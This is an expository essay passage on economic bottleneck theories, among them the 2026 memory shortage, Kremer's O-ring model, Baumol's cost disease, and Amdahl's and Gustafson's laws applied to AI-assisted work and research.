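Relieving the shortage of bandwidth helped create a shortage of memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each factory that switched to HBM made fewer gigabytes. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives figures that the market researcher IDC published in December 2026. Supply agreements and AI orders took about half of the capacity for both working memory and storage chips. IDC expected phone shipments to fall from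 1.27 billion in 2025 to about 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, and the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026.

When memory prices surged, other parts went unsold, as they had after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* that makers of phone processors lost sales because their customers could not get affordable memory.

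Memory makers responded by favouring their most profitable customers. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. More factories are coming, but IDC expects the new capacity to go to AI and servers first, with relief only in the second half of 2028. Meanwhile, *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens* (Jie, 2026) describes cutbacks by phone makers around the world, and *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) mentions reports that Apple and Samsung were considering memory from Chinese suppliers.

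The lack of bandwidth was a technical imbalance of the kind Rosenberg described, and engineers had to invent ways around it. Relieving the 2026 shortage mainly requires building factories, but the shortage also gives people a reason to find ways to use less memory. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already built a model that needed 93% less memory for its record of a conversation than the company's previous model.

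### Naming the imbalance in advance

A historian who knows how a technology turned out can nearly always find a part that lagged just before someone improved it. Rosenberg conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the lagging part before they know which parts inventors tried to improve.

Dedehayir and Mäkinen, in *Dynamics of Reverse Salience as Technological Performance Gap*, measured performance gaps between parts of the personal computer and found that games consistently lagged behind processors and graphics chips. But a performance gap does not show that the lagging part limits the whole system. Games may lag because developers write for the computers that most customers already own.

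A better measure would be how much the whole system gains when one part improves by 1%, similar to the influence Roser and colleagues measured for each process on a production line. If Rosenberg was right, patents and research spending should move within a few years towards the part whose improvement would help the system most, then move away once that part has caught up. This should happen even if the part is cheap, like a drill, which would distinguish his theory from one in which inventors try to save on whatever costs most.

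If technical imbalances direct invention, several people should also reach solutions at about the same time. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes that many inventors independently concentrated on the same few obstacles in electric power. This is weaker evidence, because a new scientific discovery can also lead many people to work on the same problem.

Hughes's theory should instead be tested by whether anyone can tell beforehand which lags the existing system can overcome. An engineer in 1883 could have used the copper formula to predict that direct current would lose the long-distance market but survive in crowded city centres. Some customers in Manhattan received it until 2007. But the engineer would probably not have foreseen that later inventions would make it practical to convert direct current to and from very high voltages. Since the 1950s, power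 companies have used high-voltage direct current for some of their longest lines.

Acemoglu and colleagues predicted that productivity in the whole economy should take off when lagging industries start to innovate faster, a prediction they called "perhaps even rash", according to Chicago Booth Review. The memory shortage allows a narrower test with a clearer date. The share of AI hardware research devoted to using less memory should grow until supply recovers, which IDC expects in late 2028, and then shrink.

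## O-ring production and weak links

One badly done task can hold back production as much as a missing part. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The development economist Michael Kremer named a theory after these seals. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), he studied products that a single mistake can ruin and argued that they help explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

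### Multiplying the quality of every task

Kremer defined the quality of a task, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker has done it. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off the value. If a product needs n tasks, expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The function doesn't let quantity replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for a bad chef by hiring two.

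Suppose a product takes ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.9. The product keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its maximum value. Perfecting one task raises this to 39%, a gain of 4 percentage points. Once nine tasks are perfect, the product keeps 90% of its maximum value, and perfecting the tenth adds the last 10 points. Each improvement makes the next one more valuable.

If one of several equally good tasks falls to a tenth of its usual level, output falls by 90% under both the O-ring function and the min function of the table workshop, so the two are easy to confuse. But under the O-ring function, a 1% improvement in any task raises output by 1%, while under the min function, only improving the worst task raises output.

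Output in the O-ring model has a maximum because no task's quality can exceed one. Perfecting a task with a quality of 0.5 doubles output, while perfecting one at 0.95 adds only about 5%. If a firm has perfected nine of its ten tasks and the tenth has a quality of 0.9, output stays at 90% of the maximum however much the firm spends on the other nine. The worst task therefore offers the largest possible gain, but a firm that can improve a better task cheaply need not fix the worst one first.

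### Why skilled workers work together

Suppose a product requires two tasks, each done by one worker, and output equals the two workers' qualities multiplied together. Of four workers, two have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5. If the good workers form one pair and the bad workers another, they produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already employs a good worker gains 0.36 by hiring a second good one instead of a bad one, while a firm with a bad worker gains 0.20, so the first firm will outbid the second for the good worker.

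The same reasoning gives the wage. Leaving out capital, a small improvement in one worker's skill raises output by nB times the product of the other workers' qualities. When everyone in the firm has the same q, and firms compete for workers,

dw/dq = nBqⁿ⁻¹, so w = Bqⁿ

With ten tasks, a worker who is 1% more skilled earns about 10% more. Capital makes wages rise even faster with skill, because firms give more equipment to workers who waste less of it. Wages are then proportional to skill raised to the power n/(1 − α), where n is the number of tasks and α is capital's share of income. With ten tasks and a capital share of one third, the exponent is 15, so workers who are 22% more skilled earn about 20 times as much, which is roughly how much richer the average American was than the average Bangladeshi around 1990.

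This shows that modest differences in skill could produce such a gap, but not that they did. The result depends heavily on n, the number of tasks, and nobody knows how many to count. Kremer pointed out that a waiter's job could be counted as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three tasks, each with a quality of 0.99. His evidence consists of broad patterns, such as rich countries specialising in complicated products like aircraft, and he acknowledged that each pattern could have other causes.

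Firms can also limit the damage from mistakes if workers can spot faulty items between stages and stop work on them. The best workers then take the last stages, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. Rembrandt, for example, had one assistant prepare the canvas and another paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself.

A bottleneck also affects how much people invest in skill. If the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting halves throughout an economy, output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for greater skill in every other task. People then have less reason to get an education, which reduces the quality of work further. Hirschman hoped that shortages would attract the investment needed to end them. Kremer agreed that scarce skills would pay well, but warned that markets may not fix bottlenecks in public services such as policing and electricity.

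### Weak links between industries

Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011) also argues that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but for a different reason. In his model, the industries' products are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. The amount of each product, unlike quality, has no upper limit.

Suppose an economy uses ten inputs in equal amounts and σ is 0.5. If nine of them became unlimited, output would rise at most tenfold, because the tenth would still limit it. If only one became unlimited, output would rise by 11%. The gain from 1% more of an input shrinks as that input becomes plentiful, whereas in Kremer's function, improving a task by 1% always raises output by 1%, until the task is perfect.

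Jones added that about half of what industries produce goes to other industries, which multiplies the damage from any problem. If productivity falls by 1% everywhere, output first falls by 1%. Industries then receive fewer inputs from one another, which lowers output by another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%.

An earlier version, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, could produce fiftyfold differences in income between countries. It also assumed that consumers switch easily between final goods, so GDP depended mainly on the most productive industries. A country could manage without good local versions of many consumer goods but would still need reliable electricity.

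### When suppliers can walk away

A chain of production can also fail when every firm in it can do its work. In 1996 official GDP in ten of the fifteen former Soviet countries was less than half its 1989 level. Unreported business accounts for part of this, but even with it included, output fell by an estimated 35% between 1989 and 1994. Freeing prices was supposed to make these economies more efficient. Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, blamed part of the collapse on bargaining between firms that had only one possible supplier or customer for many goods.

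Suppose a raw material passes through a chain of firms to become a product worth 100. Half-finished goods are worthless to anyone else, and each firm must do its work before it bargains with the next. The last firm and its supplier split the 100 equally, the supplier splits its 50 with its own supplier, and so on back along the chain. After five such bargains, the first firm, which owns the raw material, gets only about 3. If it can sell the material elsewhere for 4, it will, and the economy gets a sale worth 4 instead of a product worth 100. With n bargains, an outside offer needs to exceed only (1/2)ⁿ of the product's value to stop production.

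Central planners had prevented this by forcing firms to deliver. Western firms can usually find another supplier, sign an enforceable contract or buy the supplier. They also protect relationships they expect to last. Firms in the former Soviet Union faced weak courts and had few alternative suppliers, and many expected their customers to close.

Key workers could leave for similar reasons. In another of Blanchard and Kremer's models, each worker must decide whether to stay before knowing what the others will do. Suppose that output falls by 80% if anyone leaves, and that each worker's outside offer is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1% above what the firm can pay if everyone stays. With two key workers, expected output is 92% of the maximum. With three, it is 21%, because each worker's doubts about the others make leaving more attractive.

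Blanchard and Kremer found that output in the former Soviet Union fell furthest for goods with the most complex production processes, as their theory predicts. Firms there kept reporting shortages of inputs years after the government had freed most prices, so soft budgets and fixed prices were not the only causes of shortage. Disorganisation seems to have mattered less in Central Europe. But demand for complex goods may also have fallen, for reasons such as cuts in military orders and competition from better imports, so the pattern does not show how much of the fall in output was due to failed bargaining.

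### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Connections between tasks can also delay the relief of a bottleneck after someone has invented the solution. Almon Strowger invented automatic telephone switching in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why the transition took so long.

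AT&T knew by the early 1900s that manual switching would not work well in big cities. A thousand subscribers can form about 500,000 pairs, and 100,000 can form five billion. As the network grew, switchboards became the bottleneck and service got worse. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half its workforce.

AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around the operators who connected calls. Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like connecting calls "integral" because it interacts with nearly everything else a firm does. Automatic switching became worthwhile only after AT&T had adapted both the machines and the business. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that other firms should expect the same difficulty at their own bottlenecks, since a task that limits a whole system usually has many connections to the rest of it.

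This explains the slow start better than the slow spread after 1919. By then AT&T knew what it had to change, but the machines paid for themselves only in larger markets, where manual switching was most complicated. AT&T mechanized smaller exchanges only after the technology improved or the local population grew.

AT&T's lack of competitors may have reduced the pressure to change. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this was the main cause, because regulators let the company raise prices to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. AT&T also made its own equipment and could easily raise money, so many other firms would have faced more obstacles than it did.

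### Giving workers fewer tasks

The economist David Autor applied Kremer's theory to automation in 2015. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), he wrote that automating some steps increases the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain". Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added that workers can then spend more time on the remaining tasks.

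Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, set out a simple version of the model. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output depends on the product of the qualities. A firm can rent a machine that does a task with quality θ. If it automates k tasks, output rises when

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (ah/n)ⁿ

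Consider a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day, where a machine does each task exactly as well as the worker originally did.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Value of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | $237 |
| 2 | 4 | $400 |
| 3 | 8 | $400 |
| 4 | none | $100 |

One machine adds $137 and two together add $300. If each costs $160, the firm buys none. Once the price falls below $150, buying two is profitable, although buying only one loses money until the price falls below $137. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect adoption to come in bursts even if machines improve smoothly. A machine can also raise output despite being worse than the worker. In this example, automating one task does so as long as the machine's quality is at least 42% of the worker's original quality.

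The large gains in the table come from assuming that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, without limit. Kremer sets an upper limit on quality, so extra time helps only until the remaining tasks are perfect. In the earlier example of ten tasks at 0.9, if a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has just enough time to perfect the other nine, and output rises from 35% to 90% of the maximum. Automating a second task at 0.9 would reduce output to 81%, because the worker cannot improve the remaining tasks any further.

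Indices of "exposure" to AI usually add up the tasks in a job that AI could help with. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace if the tasks are complements, because partial automation can make the worker more valuable and raise wages. But Gans cautions in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the effect on wages is harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the whole job.

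Higher productivity can also eliminate jobs. If each worker at a calculator factory makes ten times as many calculators but customers buy no more than before, the factory needs only a tenth of its workers. Imas and a co-author are most worried about jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, where automating one task could remove the need for a worker. These arguments are mainly theoretical. Testing them would require data on how workers spend their time, and how well they do the remaining tasks, before and after a firm adopts AI.

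### Chains of steps done by AI

Gans and Goldfarb do not model the order of tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue that order matters because a worker can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result.

In their model, a product needs a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, check the result, and repeat until it succeeds. If a check takes t minutes and AI succeeds with probability q, this takes t/q minutes on average. For a chain of steps, the worker checks only the last one, but every step must succeed, so the average time is

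t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

This contains the same product as Kremer's function, but here a failure costs the worker's time instead of ruining the product. Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI success rate | Cheapest way alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes in total. Giving all three steps to AI and checking only the last takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it, because doing it by hand would break the chain.

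The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI. In another example, two steps are easy for AI and two are hard. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total time falls to about 24 minutes.

Progress in AI can therefore have little effect for a long time and then a large one. Demirer and colleagues describe a two-step job in which AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. As α rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the total time falls from 14 minutes to about 10.3. Above that level, chaining the steps saves time, and the total falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1.

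The model assumes that checking the last step reveals every earlier failure. This is reasonable for a program that either runs or crashes, but someone reading a finished report may not notice that AI used the wrong data. If checking a long chain takes much longer than checking one step, or misses serious errors, chains will be less useful than the model predicts.

Over a longer period, firms can also redesign jobs. Workers who only check AI's output may need fewer skills, which makes it cheaper to give one person a broad job. But AI could also make it easier to hand work from one person to another, which favours narrow jobs. The model does not predict which effect will be stronger.

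To test the short-run predictions, Demirer and colleagues combined records of the tasks people give to Anthropic's AI model Claude with two lists of work steps. The first covers 872 American occupations, and a language model put its tasks in order. The second covers 525 groups of business processes, in the order practitioners recorded. The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 in the first list and 1.16 in the second. Both averages are higher than chance would produce, but most runs were a single step.

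In the occupational data, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one, after allowing for differences between types of occupation or task. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference. In the business processes, AI did fewer steps when the steps suited to it were more scattered. This pattern wasn't clear in the occupational data, perhaps because the order of tasks was only the language model's estimate. These are correlations, so they don't show that rearranging the steps would lead a firm to use more AI.

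## Baumol's cost disease

When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Similarly, when factories need fewer people, services can hire them. The economist William Baumol showed that this shift can slow the whole economy's growth even if factories keep improving as fast as ever. He developed the idea with William Bowen while they were studying the performing arts. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work, however productive the rest of the economy becomes.

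### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors that use only labour. Output per worker stays constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a rate r in the progressive one. If L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers,

stagnant output = aL₁

progressive output = bL₂e^(rt)

Both sectors pay the same wage, because workers would otherwise leave for the better-paid one. Suppose the wage keeps up with productivity in the progressive sector, so that it equals We^(rt). Dividing it by output per worker gives the cost of one unit in each sector:

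C₁ = We^(rt)/a and C₂ = W/b

The cost of the progressive product stays the same, while the cost of the stagnant one rises without limit. Their ratio, (b/a)e^(rt), does not depend on the wage. If r is 4%, a concert becomes 7.4 times as expensive relative to a car in 50 years, even though the musicians are no less efficient. An hour's wage still buys as much music as it did at the start, but it covers a much larger share of the cost of a car.

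### Slower growth without a shortage

Now suppose that people keep consuming the two products in the same proportion. The progressive sector then needs fewer and fewer workers to keep up, so the ratio L₁/L₂ has to grow at the rate r. If K is the ratio at the start, then

stagnant sector's share of workers = Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt))

growth of total output = r/(1 + Ke^(rt))

The table shows the result when r is 4% and each sector starts with half the workers.

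| Year | Workers in stagnant sector | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 73% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.07% |

Total output rises by 76% in the first 50 years, but it can never more than double, because the stagnant sector can at most double its workforce. (Amdahl's law for computers, also from 1967, uses the same arithmetic.) If productivity in the stagnant sector grew by 1% a year instead of zero, overall growth would fall towards 1%.

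Growth slows in this economy because the progressive sector's share of spending falls from 50% to 12%, not because an input runs out, as timber did in the table workshop. The sector's 4% growth adds 2 percentage points to the growth of the whole economy in year 0 but only half a point in year 50. By then, a 1% productivity gain in the stagnant sector would raise total output by 0.88%, and the same gain in the progressive sector would raise it by only 0.12%.

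### When buyers can switch

Fixed proportions mean that σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the two products, is zero. If σ is higher, people buy more of other things as the price of concerts rises. The ratio of spending on the stagnant product to spending on the progressive one grows at the rate (1 − σ)r. Since labour is the only cost, the ratio of workers grows at the same rate. The next table gives the results after 50 years, with each sector's growth weighted by its current share of spending.

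| σ | Workers in stagnant sector | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 12% | 3.5% |

Growth therefore slows if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is exactly 1, and speeds up if σ is above 1.

Baumol wrote that handmade pottery and large, stately houses had become so expensive that few people bought them. But he thought families would keep paying for higher education, so its costs would take up a growing part of their incomes. City governments would face the same problem, because they spend most of their money on schools, police, hospitals and similar services. He argued that their budgets would rise even without waste or corruption.

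Income matters as well as price. If people spend a larger share of their money on health care as they get richer, workers can move into a stagnant sector even when σ is 1 or more.

### How much growth has slowed

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) tested the theory with data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. In stagnant industries, prices rose faster and output grew more slowly than in progressive ones. The slower output growth rules out strictly fixed proportions. But the stagnant industries' share of the economy still rose, as it should if σ is between 0 and 1 or if richer people prefer their products.

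Nordhaus estimated the effect on growth by comparing how fast productivity would have grown with the industry mix at the start of the period and with the mix at the end. His main estimate was that the shift had lowered growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year, but other methods gave results from 0.27 to 0.89 points.

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, found a smaller effect. They used data on 63 American industries from 1949 to 2019 and calculated how fast total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown if each industry's share of the economy had stayed at its 1948–52 average.

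| Period | TFP growth per year with the early mix of industries | Actual TFP growth per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.08% | 1.00% | 0.09 |
| 1959–69 | 1.30% | 1.10% | 0.21 |
| 1969–79 | 0.53% | 0.35% | 0.17 |
| 1979–89 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.48 |
| 1989–99 | 0.84% | 0.50% | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51% | 0.25% | 0.26 |
| 2009–19 | 0.61% | 0.48% | 0.13 |

Over the whole period, the shift lowered TFP growth by 0.24 points a year. Without it, TFP would have been 18% higher in 2019. The shift lowered growth in output per unit of labour by less, 0.16 points a year. These estimates differ from Nordhaus's partly because he compared the early mix with the final one, whereas Duernecker and colleagues compared it with each year's mix. They also included two more decades, when the effect was weaker, and adjusted for differences in workers' skills.

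These figures do not support blaming the cost disease for the slowdown of the 1970s, because growth would have fallen just as much even if the early mix of industries had not changed. The shift to services mattered more in the 1980s, when it prevented a partial recovery.

Ngai and Pissarides disputed Baumol's conclusion that growth tends towards zero. Their model includes capital, which he left out, and its economy grows at a steady rate while workers move between sectors. But Duernecker and colleagues point out that models like this often produce steady growth by measuring GDP in units of one good. In Baumol's example, income measured in cars grows by 4% a year forever, because wages buy 4% more cars each year. Growth still slows if GDP is measured the way statistical agencies measure it.

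*Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe* (Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, 2021) finds that the effect has been strongly negative in most European countries since the 1970s. *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (Bundesbank, 2026) compares the economies of 1970 and 2020, using a model of eight sectors that buy from one another, to show how the shift to services changed the value of progress in each sector. In the four largest euro area countries, a 1% rise in manufacturing TFP added much less to overall productivity in the 2020 economy than in the 1970 one. The same rise in business-related services, such as finance and information technology, generally added more. Yet TFP in these services has fallen in three of the four countries over recent decades.

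### Services that other industries buy

Baumol assumed that people consume the stagnant product themselves. In *Must the growth rate decline?*, Oulton (1999) showed that the result can be the opposite if other industries use the product as an input.

Suppose an economy makes only cars, and carmakers employ some workers directly and buy business services, such as accounting, from firms that employ the rest. TFP grows by 2% a year in carmaking and 1% in business services. Car output then grows by

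2% + (business services' share of workers) × 1%

If that share rises from 20% to 50%, growth rises from 2.2% to 2.5%, even though workers are moving into the industry that improves more slowly. When a carmaker becomes more productive, it gets more out of both its own staff and the services it buys. The 2% therefore applies to everyone's work, and the 1% is an extra gain on the work done in business services. Baumol agreed that Oulton was "absolutely right".

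In Oulton's model, workers move into business services only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between those services and a carmaker's own labour is above 1. That condition is doubtful, since Peter and Ruane found a value below 1 between purchased inputs and Indian factories' own labour and capital. Business services may have grown for other reasons, such as outsourcing. When a carmaker closes its accounts department and hires an outside firm, employment shifts to services in the statistics even if the same people do the same work.

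The argument also requires TFP in business services to rise. Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, checked this for the G7 countries except Canada. They measured the effect of shifts between industries by multiplying the change in each industry's weight in the economy by its average TFP growth. With Oulton's British data, these shifts raised annual TFP growth by 0.09 points between 1979 and 1995. With a newer international dataset, the shifts lowered it by 0.33 points over the same years. The effect was negative in all six countries, partly because measured TFP in business services was falling.

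Oulton found it implausible that business services firms had become less efficient for decades. Hartwig and Krämer therefore repeated the calculation, setting TFP growth in business services equal to the average for all market industries. The effect became positive in France, Germany and Japan but stayed negative in Italy, Britain and the United States because manufacturing, where TFP grew faster, had become a smaller share of the economy. Oulton's reasoning is sound, but growth in business services has probably not been enough to cancel the cost disease in most of these countries.

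### Are the stagnant services really stagnant?

Statisticians can count cars more easily than they can judge a meal or a medical treatment. In American restaurants and bars, for example, measured productivity fell 0.5% a year from 1947 to 2019. Duernecker and colleagues suggest how this could happen without anyone becoming less efficient. If expensive restaurants replace cheap ones, each meal takes more work, and statisticians who miss the improvement in quality will record a fall in productivity.

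Health care may be the most important case. In Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, the health economist David Cutler was uncertain about the theory because health care has a lot of technological change. In 1998, Cutler and three co-authors estimated that the real cost of treating heart attacks fell by about 1% a year between 1983 and 1994, after allowing for the value of the extra years patients lived. As services like this take up more of the economy, official figures leave out more of the economy's progress, so part of the measured slowdown may not be real.

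Some services are also no longer stagnant. Retail output per unit of labour grew by 2.1% a year from 1947 to 2019, well above the 1.2% average for services, although Baumol had used retailing as an example of a service whose productivity could not keep rising. Productivity in American information and communication services grew especially fast from the mid-1990s.

But this does not happen reliably. Duernecker and colleagues compared 37 service industries before and after 1983. Four moved from below-average to above-average productivity growth, while eleven moved the other way, and those eleven made up a larger part of the economy.

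### Will growth keep slowing?

Duernecker and colleagues expect the cost disease to slow American growth less in future than it has in the past. Most of the past slowdown came from the shift from goods to services, which are complements. Goods now make up only about a fifth of the economy, so little of that shift remains. The future slowdown depends on whether people keep shifting from progressive services to stagnant ones.

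The stagnant services' share of all service output, measured in dollars, rose until the 1970s and then levelled off, even though their relative price kept rising. Rising incomes should also have increased demand for them, since they are mostly luxuries. The simplest explanation is that buyers switched to progressive services, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups is above 1. Household spending data also supported this explanation. If this continues, stagnant services will not take over the economy. But the forecast could be too optimistic if more of the progressive services become stagnant, as eleven industries did after 1983.

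Europe's prospects look worse. Duernecker (2024), in *Deindustrialization, Structural Change and the European Productivity Dilemma*, projects that growth in 14 EU countries will decline further as stagnant industries expand. He also warns that tax credits for research may not solve the problem, because if they mainly help industries that are already progressive, those industries will need fewer workers and more people will end up in stagnant ones.

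## Amdahl's law and the limits of parallel AI labour

Growth slows in Baumol's economy because work that never speeds up takes a growing share of everyone's time. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. Some designers hoped to build much faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary jobs were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which processors seemed unable to share. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but probably not cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could then make a job at most five to seven times as fast.

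### Deriving the law

Amdahl argued in words, but the formula takes only two steps. Suppose a job takes one hour, and engineers make a share p of it s times as fast. That part now takes p/s hours, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job is therefore faster by the factor

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call 1 − p the serial fraction. The table shows what happens when it is 10%.

| Speed-up of the other 90% | Time for the job | Speed-up of the job | Time spent on the unimproved part |
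|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times | 11.4 minutes | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 6.5 minutes | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 6 minutes | 10 | 100% |

The six minutes that nobody improved become the new bottleneck. Halving them saves three minutes in every row, which makes the original job only 5% faster but the third-row job 85% faster.

### The same arithmetic in production

Suppose each program requires fixed amounts of coding and of deciding what to code, which take nine hours and one hour, and coding then becomes ten times as fast. If coders cannot make the decisions, the team produces no more than before, because the people who decide were already busy. If everyone can do both, a program takes 1.9 hours instead of 10, and the team produces 5.3 times as many programs. Amdahl's law therefore describes the second case, in which the tasks are needed in fixed proportions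 and workers can move between them.

Amdahl's law also describes a CES production function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 when no workers move between tasks. At that elasticity, output is a harmonic mean of the inputs, so making one input s times as plentiful multiplies output by 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is that input's original cost share.

Output rises further if tasks can partly replace one another and workers can also move. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses this formula for the gain:

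U = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to zero turns it back into Amdahl's law. With p at 90%, the results are as follows.

| Speed-up of the 90% | σ = 0, nobody moves | σ = 0, workers move (Amdahl) | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 1 | 9.2 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A laboratory that knows AI cannot do 10% of its work therefore still doesn't know whether its ceiling is 10 or 100.

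### Gustafson's bigger problems

For two decades engineers cited Amdahl's argument against building computers with very many processors. Then *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories ran three simulations, including one of stress in a beam, 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as one processor could. The simulations had serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

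The difference arose because the Sandia team had made the problems bigger. People who get a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, instead of the old simulation in less time. The serial work, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If it takes a share f of the time on a machine with N processors, one processor would need f + N(1 − f) times as long, so

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)f

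Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are mathematically identical and differ only in how they define the serial fraction. Suppose a job takes an hour on ten processors, including six minutes of serial work. Gustafson's law uses the serial share of that hour, 10%, and gives a speed-up of 9.1. A single processor would need 546 minutes, and Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up using the serial share of that time, 1.1%.

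Researchers can make the same kind of switch. When code took a long time to write, a team might have spent a week deciding which of twenty training methods to try. If coding takes almost no time, the team can build all twenty and compare the results. It is then using coding, which AI has sped up, in place of judgement, which AI may not have sped up.

A simulation with a thousand times as much detail is seldom a thousand times as useful, and the same is true of extra code. Kwa mentions colleagues who used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. A commenter on Kwa's note wrote that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

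### Unautomated tasks, waiting and duplication

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically, while others see it as one more software tool. They disagree partly about which limits will remain as AI improves.

Better AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, cutting this share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times, and cutting it to 1% raises the maximum to 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the maximum most. One of these tasks may be checking results, which Google DeepMind has called the new bottleneck in science that uses AI agents.

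Experiments also take calendar time. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each requiring two weeks of human work and then a three-week training run. If AI does the human work instantly, the project still takes 30 weeks instead of 50. Adding AI workers can't shorten this further, because each experiment depends on the one before. They can work on other projects during the wait if the laboratory has enough chips, so waiting limits a single line of research more than the laboratory's total output. Better AI can shorten the wait by writing faster training code, or by choosing experiments so well that the project needs only six. It can't remove the wait if some effects appear only in long training runs.

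Duplicated effort is a separate problem. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, the pace of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ, often called the parallelisation exponent, is below 1 if researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 126 times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on the speedup.

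If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they test only 63 different ideas on average, while a manager who assigned the ideas could cover all 100. Copies of one AI model may duplicate more work than people do because they tend to think alike, but they can also share notes faster. Better models might coordinate better, but λ is not guaranteed to rise with ability. Faster workers avoid much of the problem because someone who thinks ten times as fast can use the result of the first experiment to choose the second, which ten copies working at once cannot do.

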